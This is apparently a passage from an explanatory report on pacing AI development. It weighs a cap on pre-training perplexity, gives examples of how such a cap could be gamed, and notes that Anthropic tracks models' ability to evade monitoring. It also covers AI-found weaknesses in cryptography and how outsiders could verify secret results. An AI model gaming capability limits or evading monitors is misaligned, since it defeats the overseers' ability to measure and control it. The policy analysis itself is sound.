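|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a company could change its loss by altering how it trains or evaluates a model. A limit could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

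*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming such a limit. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, which any limit would permit. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might not notice a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow progress and developers could improve the rule over time. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods, since a company could otherwise save up its improvements and advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

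Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. When perplexity stayed fixed, the models' scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the other stages of training.

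Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their examples suggest, since Pachocki also wanted to combine perplexity with other measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to track models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each company measures loss on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only the trends. A combined measure would be harder to game than loss alone, but it would again depend on saturated benchmarks and private judgments, and loss is attractive because it avoids them.

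### Discoveries that are dangerous to publish

New knowledge can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

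The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength in bits, which makes a key far more than twice as easy to break. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength, for example, takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. At 64 bits, it takes about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Because nobody had deployed HAWK, Anthropic could publish this finding and let specialists examine it. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Ivezic. Few people had a stronger reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is very good evidence that the attack was correct.

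HAWK had also survived two years of expert review. If earlier models had failed to find a weakness, examiners could easily have concluded that none existed. A developer who had used that failure as evidence that the models' abilities were within a safe limit would have been relying on a problem that looked unsolvable but could be solved.

The findings announced on December 5 are harder to assess. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

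This secrecy seems justified. Software companies often fix a flaw before they publish it, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than updating one program. The secrecy also means that cryptographers can't do what they did with HAWK.

Outsiders do have some evidence. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency's confirmation matters more than the companies' own word because it has experts who can judge such a result and doesn't sell the models. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to the newer standards on the most sensitive American networks. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved their switch up to the first half of 2027, which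 suggests they take the findings seriously.

Other evidence is less useful. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, but that shows only that traders were worried. Two companies made discoveries separately, which would count as replication if both had found the same weakness, but outsiders don't know whether they did. According to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026), the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. This rules out one possibility but doesn't show what the models achieved.

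A company can keep a result secret but publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that the company had that text by the date it published the fingerprint, but not that the text is correct. First Proof's encrypted answers served a similar purpose.

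If an attack is practical, outsiders could also test it by setting a new challenge that nobody could meet without it. A correct answer, such as the factors of RSA-896, would show that the method works and need not reveal how. Such a challenge couldn't test a weakness that shortens a calculation but still leaves it impossibly long. The new findings may be of that kind, since both companies see no immediate threat.

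Neither method would show how much of the work the models did. To judge that, outsiders would need to see the prompts, the failed attempts and an account of what people contributed, all of which could reveal the method. For now, only the companies and the officials they have briefed can judge whether a model found the weaknesses largely by itself or specialists guided it to them. The companies could publish more after the internet has moved to newer standards, but some risk would remain. If the affected algorithms include any used for encryption, messages that someone has already copied and stored would still have only the old encryption.
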